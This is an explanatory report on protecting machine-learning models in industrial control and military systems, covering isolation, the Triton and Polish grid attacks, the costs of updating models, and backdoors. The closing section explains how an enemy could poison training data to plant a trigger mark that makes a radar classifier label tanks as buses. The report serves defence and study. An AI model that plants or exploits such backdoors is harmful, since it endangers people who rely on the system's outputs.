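At level 1, a programmable logic controller reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs, usually many times a second. Level 2 systems send it targets, such as a chlorine level of 2 milligrams per litre. Sensor readings travel up through the levels, and commands travel down. Intruders often enter through the business network, because it is the part with email and an internet connection, and move down from there.

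A forecasting model might predict tomorrow's demand for water so that the pumps can fill the reservoir overnight, when electricity is cheap. The model needs weather forecasts from outside, which are harder to get on an isolated network. If its prediction is wrong, the plant loses some money, and operators usually have hours to notice.

A fault detector can fail by missing faults or by raising too many false alarms. Suppose a detector checks the plant once a minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks. It will raise about 526 false alarms a year. If the plant has five real faults that year, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine, and operators will soon stop taking them seriously. For this reason, CISA advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones.

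Other models produce recommendations, such as a chlorine dose, and operators decide whether to follow them. A few models adjust the settings directly, and their mistakes can get worse before anyone notices.

Models that forecast, detect faults or give advice need only a copy of the plant's data, so a plant can run them outside the control network and send them readings through a data diode, which lets data flow only outward. A model that adjusts settings has to run inside the network because it must send commands to the controllers. Fixing the weights in hardware is most useful there, because an intruder who altered them could change how a pump runs.

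### Why keeping the plant running comes first

Infrastructure operators usually put availability and safe failure ahead of secrecy because they can't easily suspend service, as a bank can by closing its website for an hour when it suspects an intruder. Water keeps flowing into a treatment plant whether or not its computers work, and a hospital needs electricity all night.

Safe failure means that engineers decide in advance what each device should do when something breaks. A chlorine pump should normally stop, while a pump that cools a reactor should keep running. The rule in office security is to refuse access when in doubt, but in a control room that can be dangerous because the person locked out may be trying to stop an accident. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes projects on some safety controllers that came with two built-in accounts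 the owner couldn't remove. The accounts were there so that staff could always get in during an emergency, but an intruder could use them too.

The same priorities affect secure boot. If the model's weights don't match the signed hash, the device won't start. For a drone crew this means a lost flight, but in a plant it stops the process. To prevent that, a designer can keep a second, known-good copy of the weights in read-only memory or let the controller run without the model.

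Secrecy still has some value. CISA points out that network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay useful to attackers for a long time. Pressure and flow readings normally become less useful quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of the data for years.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners organised their voluntary guidance around four principles. Owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, consider whether a plant needs AI for the job, set up clear responsibilities and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

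Its most concrete advice on networks is to send data out of the plant to the model instead of giving the model a standing connection into the plant. If the data must reach a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and a monitored holding area. This keeps a cloud service that predicts pump failures from becoming a permanent route to the pumps.

This arrangement still has a gap. If an operator reads a recommended dose on one screen and types it into another, the operator carries the model's output back into the plant. A tampered model could therefore affect dosing without breaching the diode. To limit this risk, the controller should reject any dose outside a fixed range, whoever enters it.

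The agencies advise owners to limit AI that actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, and to ensure that any process using AI can fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because these models can generate plausible but false information.

CISA gives a fictional example of a sensible first use, in which a company uses a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and recommend maintenance. The aim is to cut downtime by 25%, and the main risk is that the company replaces a part too early. In a separate example of oversight, a maintenance model has read-only access to plant data, so it can't operate anything.

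This caution fits badly with the agencies' suggestion that software safety thresholds can move from fixed settings towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. A fixed rule such as "close the valve above 8 bar" is easy to test, but a learned model of what is normal is much harder to test and is safer as an addition to the fixed rule than as a replacement. The agencies also want owners to keep refining models with new plant data, which is impossible when the weights are formed in a chip's wiring.

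### One-way links in nuclear plants, and zones elsewhere

US nuclear plants have had detailed advice on one-way links since at least 2010, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published Regulatory Guide 5.71. The guide describes a method that NRC staff accept for meeting the agency's rules on cyber attack, but plants may use other methods that satisfy the same rules. The model design in the 2010 edition has five levels, numbered in the opposite direction from the Purdue model's, so level 4 is the most protected and contains the safety systems. Data may flow only outward from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. The NRC issued a revised edition in February 2023 and announced it in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

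Under that design, a fault-detection model at level 2 could receive readings from a reactor's cooling system but couldn't send anything back. A model that controlled the cooling would have to run at level 4, and somebody would have to carry in every update by hand.

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, gives owners more freedom. Owners divide a plant into zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the paths between zones. As the IEC explains, they then assess the risks of each zone and conduit and set a target security level. Part 3-3 lists the technical requirements for each level, from level 1, which covers accidental misuse, to level 4, which covers skilled attackers with large resources. A water company might put its chlorine controllers in one zone and the anomaly detector in another, then decide that the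 conduit between them needs a diode, though another company could reasonably choose a firewall.

The nuclear design is easier to inspect, because inspectors can simply see whether a diode is installed. The zone method suits industries where a small pumping station and a large refinery need different protection, but it depends heavily on an honest risk assessment.

The 2026 changes to IEC 62443 are still drafts, so buyers cannot yet rely on them as rules. BSI's *BS EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/AA Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) is a draft amendment to part 4-1, which covers how suppliers develop secure products. A European draft amendment to part 4-2, which covers components such as controllers, finished its enquiry stage in June. iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) gives August 2027 as the amendment's publication date.

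The guidance in iTeh Standards' *IEC PAS 62443-1-6:2025* (2025) may matter more for isolation. It describes how to apply the standards to internet-connected industrial devices and allows virtual as well as physical zones. If a virtual zone's boundary exists only in software, the zone is filtered and not air-gapped.

### Triton and the key in the wrong position

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Their malware is now known as Triton, TRISIS or HatMan. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they used it in June and again in August. The US government blames TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian state.

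A safety system is a second set of controllers, separate from the ones that run the process. It monitors pressures and temperatures and shuts the process down if they become dangerous. The plant used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric, each with three processors that run the same program and vote on the result. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This guards against a faulty processor or a flipped bit, but it gives no protection when all three run the same malicious program.

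Each controller also had a physical key switch that blocked changes to its program in the "run" position and allowed them in the "program" position. Dragos found that the key had been in the "program" position while the plant was operating. Yehonatan Kfir of the security company Radiflow explained that operators often leave it there so that engineers can make changes remotely.

The attackers moved from the office network through the control network to a computer that could program the safety controllers. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) reconstructs how the malware then checked the position of the key and loaded a program onto the controller. That program exploited a flaw to gain full privileges, then changed the firmware, the controller's basic software, in working memory. It also tampered with a check that compared working memory with the permanent copy.

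From then on, the controller would obey the attackers' commands with the key in any position, including "run". A full reset would have removed the changes, because the malware had altered only the working copy. The working copy is also the weak point of a write-protected model.

The attackers were caught because their software had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The designers deserve credit for a system that stopped the plant when it could not confirm it was working correctly, but more carefully written malware might have stayed hidden.

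Dragos thought that turning the controller's key to run mode would have made the attack much harder, since the controller would have rejected arbitrary changes to its logic. Dragos also wrote in December 2017 that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the product. However, it hadn't received all the malicious files, and CISA later identified a flaw in firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. According to CISA, the attackers could use the flaw only after the controller had accepted their program. The key therefore looks decisive against this version of the malware, though perhaps not against every possible attack.

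According to a US government analysis quoted by SecurityWeek, damage to a safety system doesn't by itself make a working process malfunction. People would be in danger only if the process also went wrong, by accident or through a second attack. Dragos considered an unnecessary shutdown the most likely result, because physical destruction would require detailed knowledge of the plant. But the attackers had gone to great trouble to reach the safety system, and a second attack on the process would have been the obvious reason to do so.

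Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Schneider Electric advised users never to leave the key in the program position when nobody is configuring the controller, and to remove it and lock it away. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm is probably the most useful of these measures, because it works even when somebody forgets the key. A write-protect switch on the water plant's detector should have a similar alarm.

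Later Triconex controllers require signed programming, but CISA warns that an attacker who controls the programming computer could sign malicious changes with the certificates stored on it. So it's better to stop the attacker from reaching that computer. Dragos compares several ways to do this, from a firewall that allows only reading to a data diode or a completely separate safety network. Complete separation is the most secure, but the plant then loses safety readings that could help it run the ordinary process.

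### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers sabotaged equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes how the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto Hitachi controllers, which then restarted endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Even if all 30 had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable. The failed systems did not use AI, but a model stored on one of those controllers would have failed too.

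None of the farms had an air gap. Each had a firewall with a remote login page on the internet and no second login step, and many devices behind it still had their factory passwords.

Hitachi had already introduced a check on firmware signatures, but owners had to switch it on. The controllers at the affected farms ran four firmware versions. Only the newest supported the check, and nobody had enabled it. The check might not have helped, because it had a flaw that let attackers bypass it until a later version fixed it. The attack is therefore a good argument for protection that hardware enforces from the day of delivery, so that it doesn't depend on a contractor switching it on.

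A signature check at start-up would have solved only part of the problem. If an intruder overwrites the only copy of the firmware, secure boot blocks the damaged file, but the controller still doesn't work. The device also has to reject the bad file before storing it, or keep a good copy that the intruder can't alter. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* stresses that devices without firmware verification can suffer permanent damage, so plants need a plan for replacing them.

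CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes another attack the same morning, on a power plant that also heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers broke into a router at a wind farm that was connected to a private mobile network, in which devices use special SIM cards to join a closed network instead of the internet. Through this network they reached a controller at the plant that had a factory password. The network was configured to let any device contact any other, which CERT Polska found was common in Poland. It now recommends that plants trust such networks no more than the internet.

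Once inside, the attackers put Siemens controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The reset erased logs that could have helped the investigation. No customer lost heat or electricity. The company first blamed engineers doing maintenance that day.

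Fixed hardware would not have prevented this shutdown, because "stop" is a legitimate command that leaves the program unchanged. An attacker could stop a controller just as easily even if its program and weights were in read-only memory. A real air gap would have blocked the route through the mobile network.

It's unclear who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

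### When the readings are false

An attacker can also falsify the model's input without changing the model. If a tampered chlorine probe always shows 2 milligrams per litre, the detector raises no alarm even when the real level is five times higher. If the probe shows too little chlorine and a model controls the dosing pump, the model will add more. A dirty probe can have the same effect without an attacker.

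Physical plausibility checks compare readings that have to agree. If a plant treats 300 cubic metres of water an hour and the pump adds 600 grams of chlorine, the average dose is

600 g ÷ 300 m³ = 2 g/m³,

which is the same as 2 milligrams per litre. If the pump is adding 3,000 grams an hour, the dose is 10 milligrams per litre. Some of the chlorine reacts with dirt in the water, so the probe should show a little less than 10, but a reading of 2 would be very suspicious.

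A storage tank allows a similar check. If 300 cubic metres flow in each hour and 200 flow out, the tank gains 100. If its floor area is 200 square metres, the level should rise by half a metre an hour. A gauge that shows no change contradicts the flow meters, although the check doesn't identify which instrument is wrong.

Such checks have to tolerate small mismatches because every meter has errors, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If the plant ignores any mismatch below 5 cubic metres an hour, an attacker could hide the loss of almost 120 cubic metres in a day, or 60 centimetres of water in the tank. Adding up the mismatches over time would reveal the loss, but a harmless meter error would add up too, so staff would have to recalibrate the meters regularly or accept more false alarms.

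An attacker who controls all the readings can make them agree with each other. Stuxnet showed that malware in a controller can intercept sensor readings before they reach anyone who relies on them. The plant therefore needs some evidence that doesn't pass through that controller. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, and against their own senses. At the water plant, a technician can test a sample by hand, and a separate meter on the dosing pump's motor can show how fast the motor is running.

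Independent safety systems apply the same idea to shutdowns. Suppose the ordinary controls go dangerously wrong once in ten years and the safety system fails to respond once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, the expected accident rate is

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years. The multiplication is no longer valid if both systems use the same chlorine probe, or if an intruder can reach both through one network. A machine-learning model therefore shouldn't be part of both systems, however well its weights are protected.

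The simplest safety devices have no software, so a remote attacker can't reprogram them. The water company could buy a dosing pump that can't deliver more than 1,200 grams an hour, which limits the dose to 4 milligrams per litre at normal flow. If the flow fell to 100 cubic metres an hour, the same pump could still produce 12 milligrams per litre, so the plant would also need a mechanical switch that cuts the pump's power when the flow drops.

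Manual operation is the last resort, and it requires people. The grid substations the attackers hit in Poland are typically unmanned, while the heating plant had staff on site who could respond within the hour. CISA warns that workers who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Operators need valves they can turn by hand, gauges they can read without the network, and regular practice. A plant can test whether its staff still manage without the model by switching it off for a shift during normal operation.

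## What does it cost to update an isolated or fixed model?

Every model goes out of date, and an air gap or fixed hardware makes correcting it slower and more expensive. Each update also gives someone a chance to introduce a tampered version. So the owner has to weigh the cost and risk of an update against the mistakes an old model makes.

### How models go out of date

A model can lose accuracy when its owner moves it, because the inputs change while the weights stay the same. *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a US Navy call for research proposals, explains that the Navy's recognition software was made for seabeds that are even and have little marine life. In coastal waters, plants and animals produce so much clutter that the software has trouble telling them from targets.

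An enemy can cause drift on purpose. In Ukraine, crews have covered tanks with netting, cages and sheds of sheet metal to protect them from small drones. A radar classifier trained on bare tanks may not recognise one inside a metal shed. Both sides have also begun to control some drones through long optical fibres, because jamming cut their radio links. Accounts of the war usually put the time between a new technique and a countermeasure at weeks or a few months, though it varies a lot with the technology. If a classifier takes six months to update, several new techniques and countermeasures could appear before the update is ready.

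Drift at the water plant is slower and easier to predict. A new pump has a different normal flow, and river water changes with the seasons. Operators usually know about such changes in advance, so they can schedule updates accordingly.

An isolated model sends no reports to its supplier, so the owner has to look for drift. One way is to have people check a random sample of its answers every month. If the true accuracy is 90% and they check 400 answers, the margin of error is about

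2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. A fall of one point would be invisible in a single month's sample. To reduce the margin to one point, they would have to check 3,600 answers.

### The stages of an update

Suppose the enemy has started putting cages on its tanks, and the radar classifier misses many of the modified tanks. Updating the classifier takes nine stages. The times below come from different systems or are invented for illustration, so they can't be added up.

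1. Drone crews record radar images, including ones that the classifier got wrong.
2. Staff move the images out of the isolated system. Someone may have to check them for secrets first.
3. People label the vehicles. At 30 seconds an image, 20,000 images take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for one person.
4. Engineers retrain the model. For the Navy's mine-hunting models, the time fell from 12 months to six days, according to the supplier's own account in Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*.
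5. Engineers test the new weights on caged tanks and on everything the old model could already recognise. To show with 95% confidence that the model mistakes fewer than 1% of ambulances for tanks, they need about 300 ambulance images without a single such mistake.
6. Officials approve the new version and the supplier signs it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".
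7. Someone carries the weights in, or sends them through a one-way link.
8. Technicians install them. In 1991, crews had to shut down the Patriot air-defence system for at least one to two hours for each new version of its software, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors.
9. The device confirms that the hash is right, and technicians run a few images with known answers.

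Copying the file is seldom what takes the time. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit a second, it takes

140 × 8 / 1 = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. The radar classifier takes a fifth of a second. If the review before the transfer lasts three months, a link ten times as fast would save only 17 minutes.

Getting a disc to a distant base in wartime is another matter.

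### Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery was supposed to protect the area but never fired. The fault was a rounding error in the Patriot's software, which used no machine learning, but the case is useful here because investigators reconstructed the timeline of the correction almost day by day.

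The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tick therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The battery had been running for just over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and processed only data from that part of the sky. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in a third of a second. GAO calculated that the search area had shifted by 687 metres, so the system was searching the wrong place.

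Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Israeli army had found the problem and sent the Americans data showing that after eight hours of running, the Patriot's search area was off by 20%. The error grew steadily and the Patriot would lose its target at 50%, so the limit was about 20 hours. The US Army didn't calculate this limit because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They did correct the software, and released the new version on 16 February.

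That version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the time it took to arrange aircraft and lorries in wartime. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, reports that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but that nobody installed it in this battery until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape spent two days in the country before reaching Dhahran. Either way, delivery took longer than the five days between the Israeli data and the release of the correction.

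Restarting the computer was a much simpler remedy that required no software delivery. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the search area, but it didn't say how long was too long. An order to restart every eight hours would probably have been enough. This isn't certain, because Army investigators called the software fault only the most likely explanation for the battery's failure to fire and said they would never know for sure.

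The Americans also had less evidence than the Israelis. Portable data recorders were available, but US commanders left them off for fear that they would shut the system down unexpectedly. Their caution is understandable, because the Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and a battery that received every version would have been out of action for at least six to twelve hours in total. But a recorder on an American battery might have exposed the fault sooner. The owner of an isolated classifier must also choose whether to record its mistakes, which takes effort and may interfere with its operation.

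### Project AMMO: from months to days

The US Navy uses underwater drones that search for mines with sonar and cameras. Beck and Plumb (2025) write in *DIU and CDAO* that when the Navy moved some of these drones to a new area, the model began to report mines that weren't there. Beck ran the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and Plumb was the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer.

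The Navy had to work across separate secure networks, so people flew hard drives from place to place, and an update to the model took six months. A technology company would have added new images, retrained the model and sent it out over the internet. A hard drive can travel around the world in a couple of days, so most of the six months must have gone on other things, presumably waiting for people, computers and permission.

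Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) gave the Navy a permanent system for updating its models. The software gathers sonar and camera data, tracks how well each model performs, and helps engineers retrain, test and release new versions. The Navy tried it in an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that update time fell 97%, from six months to a few days.

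The suppliers' figures don't quite match. Latent AI, which provides part of the software, repeats the 97% figure, which would mean about five and a half days, but elsewhere claims an 18-fold reduction, which would mean about ten. Domino, the main contractor, counts retraining and installation separately, and says retraining fell from 12 months to six days and installation on the drones from six months to six days. It is unclear whether the official six months covered both jobs or only the installation. All the figures show a drop from months to days, and the officials who ran the programme also report one, so the broad result is credible.

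The published figures measure retraining time, not accuracy, so it is less clear whether the quickly retrained models find more mines. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters report, Domino's chief operating officer Thomas Robinson said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment. Faster retraining only helps if someone has collected pictures or sonar scans of Iranian mines.

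Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a $16.5 million award for the system in April 2025, and a year later the Navy signed a contract worth up to $99.7 million. These sums pay for more than updates, so they don't show what a single update costs.

AMMO kept the weights replaceable, so although a drone has no network connection under water, technicians can load new weights when it comes back. If the Navy had built the weights into a chip's wiring, the software could still have produced a better model in six days, but the drones would have needed new chips to run it.

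### The F-35: when testing can't keep up

A new version helps little if it isn't fit to use. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, almost all of it a different kind of software from a small image classifier. According to the Pentagon's annual test report on the aircraft, as described in Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg story, the latest version of the software was "mostly unusable" for much of 2025 because it was unstable, lacked functions and kept showing new defects. Testers completed only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests, mainly because of staff cuts and changed funding priorities, but they still found more weaknesses.

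Software delays can leave finished hardware unusable. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could perform all their assigned missions fell to 25% in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed part of that year's decline to new jets that software delays had left unable to perform their missions. Scarce parts and corrosion also contributed. The Pentagon had already tried to pressure the manufacturer. Losey (2024), in *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*, reported that it was withholding $5 million per jet until the new aircraft could fly in combat. For 36 jets, that would come to $180 million.

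These delays concern the operating software. The F-35 also carries mission data, separate files that describe the radars and other equipment it may encounter. Specialist laboratories can revise those files for a new threat without rewriting the program that uses them, but they still have to test the changes because a wrong entry could make the aircraft misidentify a radar. Even so, it is sensible to store information that changes often separately from the code, and this approach suits a fixed model too.

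### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 gives a rough measure of how much work it takes to update language models on classified networks. This was harder than an ordinary update because the department had to switch to other companies' models. It removed Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic, not because the model had drifted.

On 26 February, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* cited people familiar with the matter, who estimated that the military might not have an equally powerful tool on its classified networks for three months or longer, and that replacing the capability could take twelve months or longer. The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned summary of a court opinion, dates the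 formal order to 6 March. The order gave staff 180 days, which ended on 2 September.

In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

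Emil Michael gave his figure of about 90% on 10 September, eight days after the formal deadline. He told Vincent and other reporters that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting users, programs or tasks, so the figure is hard to compare with anything else.

On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 213 days after the formal order. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report, quotes people who said staff had still been using Claude the week before. MeriTalk received the same department statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The statement doesn't give the day the last use ended. The BBC's sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven, the Palantir system that Michael said had switched months earlier. Some parts of Maven may have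 taken longer than others, but neither account explains the difference.

People who know the system disagree about which part of replacing a model is hard. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The magazine concluded that the swap takes minutes but retraining users takes much longer. Kahn put more weight on separately disconnecting each program that relies on Claude, and on the strict security reviews the replacement has to pass before it can run on a classified system. Defense One's sources said operators would also have to change the data they fed into the models and check that each replacement worked as expected.

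Palantir's source is probably right about installation, since loading different weights onto suitable computers isn't difficult. But installation is only one of the nine stages. Kahn's description fits the seven months better, and she told the BBC afterwards that such models are "not just plug and play". But seven months is a poor measure of the technical work alone, because the United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline, and commanders had good reason not to give up a tool they relied on during the war.

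Users need time to adjust to a new model because each model makes different mistakes. Analysts who had worked with Claude for months knew which answers to check twice, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made others. The people with the most elaborate ways of working had the most to relearn. A new version of the same model can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, so users of the radar classifier should learn how its mistakes have changed as well as its average accuracy. For example, the crew needs to know if version 4 finds more caged tanks but confuses more lorries with buses.

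Hardware can also limit the choice of model. A defence official told Defense One that Claude had been the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud service. Google and OpenAI were more closely tied to other clouds, and Google's model to Google's own chips. If trying another model requires different computers, an isolated site has to buy them, approve them and carry them in, while a company with an internet connection can rent them for an afternoon.

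### How often should the owner update?

Suppose an update costs C and has a probability p of introducing a compromise that causes a loss L. Each update then costs C + pL on average, or (C + pL)/T a month if the next one is T months away.

Waiting costs money too. Suppose the model loses d percentage points of accuracy a month, and each lost point costs k dollars a month. Accuracy is down by 0 points just after an update and by dT points just before the next. The average loss is therefore dT/2 points, which costs kdT/2 a month. The total is

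cost per month = (C + pL)/T + kdT/2.

A short interval makes the first term large and a long one makes the second large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2(C + pL) / (kd)).

In this invented example, updating the radar classifier costs $200,000 and has a 1% chance of introducing a compromise that would cost $10 million, so pL is $100,000. The model loses half a point of accuracy a month and each lost point costs $48,000 a month, so kd is $24,000 per month squared. The best interval between updates is then √(600,000 / 24,000) = √25 = 5 months.

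If the weights are built into a chip's wiring, updating the model in 500 drones requires new chips. New masks and testing might cost $3 million, and making and fitting the chips might cost $4,000 per drone, or $2 million, for a total of $5 million.

| | New weights file | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an update (C) | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Best interval | 5 months | about 21 months |
| Accuracy lost just before the next update | 2.5 points | about 10 points |
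| Average cost per month | $120,000 | about $495,000 |

The chip costs 25 times as much as the file, but the best interval between updates is only about four times as long, because the formula takes a square root. Liu and colleagues estimated that remaking their 16-chip language model would cost $44.3 million. At that cost, the best interval would be about five years, and few people would want to use a language model that old.

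The owner doesn't have to get the interval exactly right. Updating half as often as the formula recommends, or twice as often, raises the monthly cost by only 25%.

An update costs more the longer it takes from start to finish. The formula assumes that a new model is up to date on the day it arrives. If its training data are already D months old by then, the model stays D months further behind throughout its life, which adds kdD a month. A delay of six months adds $144,000, more than all the other costs of the weights file together, while a delay of six days adds less than $5,000.

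With these numbers, using a system like AMMO to cut the delay from six months to six days would save about $139,000 a month. If the system cost $16.5 million, it would pay for itself in ten years with one classifier, or in one year if ten similar classifiers shared it. The Navy's figures would be very different, since missing one mine can mean losing a ship and its crew.

The formula also assumes that accuracy falls steadily, but it can fall suddenly when an enemy changes its equipment. A ten-point drop would cost $480,000 a month in this example, so a $300,000 update would pay for itself in about 19 days. A new chip would take more than ten months, by which time the enemy may have changed its equipment again. For the radar classifier, a fixed timetable should be a minimum, with extra updates when something important changes.

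A bigger weakness of the formula is that it needs a dollar cost for mistakes. A plant can estimate the cost of a false alarm from staff time, but nobody can credibly do the same for a classifier labeling an ambulance as a tank. The formula is still useful for comparing designs, because it shows how costly a mistake would have to be before a permanent chip becomes the wrong choice.

### A fixed core with replaceable parts

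The owner can fix most of a model and leave a small part open to change. In an image classifier, most layers turn the picture into a list of features, such as edges, shapes and bright corners. The last layer combines the features into a score for each class. If there are 512 features and ten classes, that layer has only

512 × 10 = 5,120

weights, about 0.02% of the classifier's 25 million. A factory could build everything else into the chip and leave those 5,120 in rewritable memory. Engineers could then correct some mistakes, or add a class for caged tanks, with a file of about five kilobytes.

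Changing the last layer works only if the fixed layers already detect the right features. If they don't distinguish a cage from a farm shed, no change to the last layer can recover the difference. The last layer is also a security risk, because someone who can rewrite it can make the model label every bus as a tank. Like the adapters on Taalas's chip, it needs a signature and repeated checks.

A cruder solution is to put the chip with the weights on a replaceable module, a small card that technicians can change without replacing the whole device. The owner avoids buying a new computer for each drone, but still has to pay for new chips and wait, usually for months, while a factory makes them.

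### Two stored versions

A device with room for two copies of the model can be updated with very little interruption. It keeps running version 3 while a technician writes version 4 to the spare space. Then it restarts, checks the signature and runs version 4 on some stored images with known answers. If version 4 gets them wrong, the device automatically returns to version 3. The extra 25 megabytes of storage for the radar classifier costs almost nothing. For the 140-gigabyte language model, the second copy is a more noticeable expense.

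If the device raised the version counter straight away, the counter would block this return to version 3. A reasonable compromise is a trial period of perhaps two weeks, after which the device raises the counter and erases version 3.

During the trial, the device can also run both models on the same images and show the crew only the old model's answers. If the models disagree on 2% of 10,000 images, analysts need to look at only 200 to find out which model is usually right. This won't catch mistakes that both models make, and it roughly doubles the computing work, which may be too much for a small drone. A water plant can do it easily because its detector has a minute between checks.

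### Approving the route instead of every version

If approval is what takes months, the owner can ask officials to approve a way of updating instead of each new version. The Pentagon has a form of this for software, which it calls continuous authorisation. For the radar classifier, officials might agree in advance to accept any update that meets these conditions:

- The program and the number of weights stay the same.
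- No class loses more than one percentage point on a fixed set of test images.
- Two people from different teams have signed the file.
- The old version stays on the device for a trial period.

Anything else, such as a new kind of sensor or a change to the program, would go through the full review. A similar rule could let the water plant's operators adjust the alarm threshold within set limits without waiting for new weights.

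Pre-approving an update route saves the most time when updates are frequent and similar. It does little for an unusual emergency, and it doesn't shorten the collection or labelling of data. It also makes the route more attractive to attackers, because someone who steals both signing keys or tampers with the training images could get a bad model into every drone within days. The fixed test images would not reveal a backdoor if none of them contained its trigger. In the formula, a pre-approved route lowers C but may raise p. If the price of an update falls from $200,000 to $50,000 while the risk of a compromise rises from 1% to 3%, the average cost of an update rises from $300,000 to $350,000.

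Officials can limit that risk by sending each new version to a few devices first. If ten of 500 drones fly with version 4 for two weeks, an ordinary fault will probably show up before the other 490 receive the update. A backdoor probably won't show up if the attacker waits to trigger it until the whole fleet has the new version.

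## How can a model be compromised before it is installed?

A matching hash proves that the weights on a device are the ones officials approved, but not that those weights were sound. If the approved weights contain a backdoor, a chip with built-in weights keeps it permanently, whereas an owner who replaces the weights every few months might remove it by accident.

An enemy might want the radar classifier to report a bus whenever a vehicle has a certain mark on its roof, such as a cross of metal strips that shows up on radar. With a backdoor, the enemy chooses the mark first and then makes sure the model learns to respond to it. Reflector attacks instead exploit weaknesses that a model has even when no one has tampered with its training.

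### Three ways in

The enemy can poison the training data by slipping in images of marked tanks labelled "bus". The training algorithm adjusts the weights to fit whatever labels it receives, so it finds weights that detect the mark. In the earlier example, raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus gave a confidence of about 84% in "tank". Suppose the network now also has an internal signal m, which is 1 when the mark is present and 0 otherwise, and the last layer adds 10m to the score for bus. An unmarked tank still gets 84%. For a marked tank, the score for bus rises to 11, and

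p(bus) = e^11 / (e^4 + e^2 + e^11) ≈ 99.9%.

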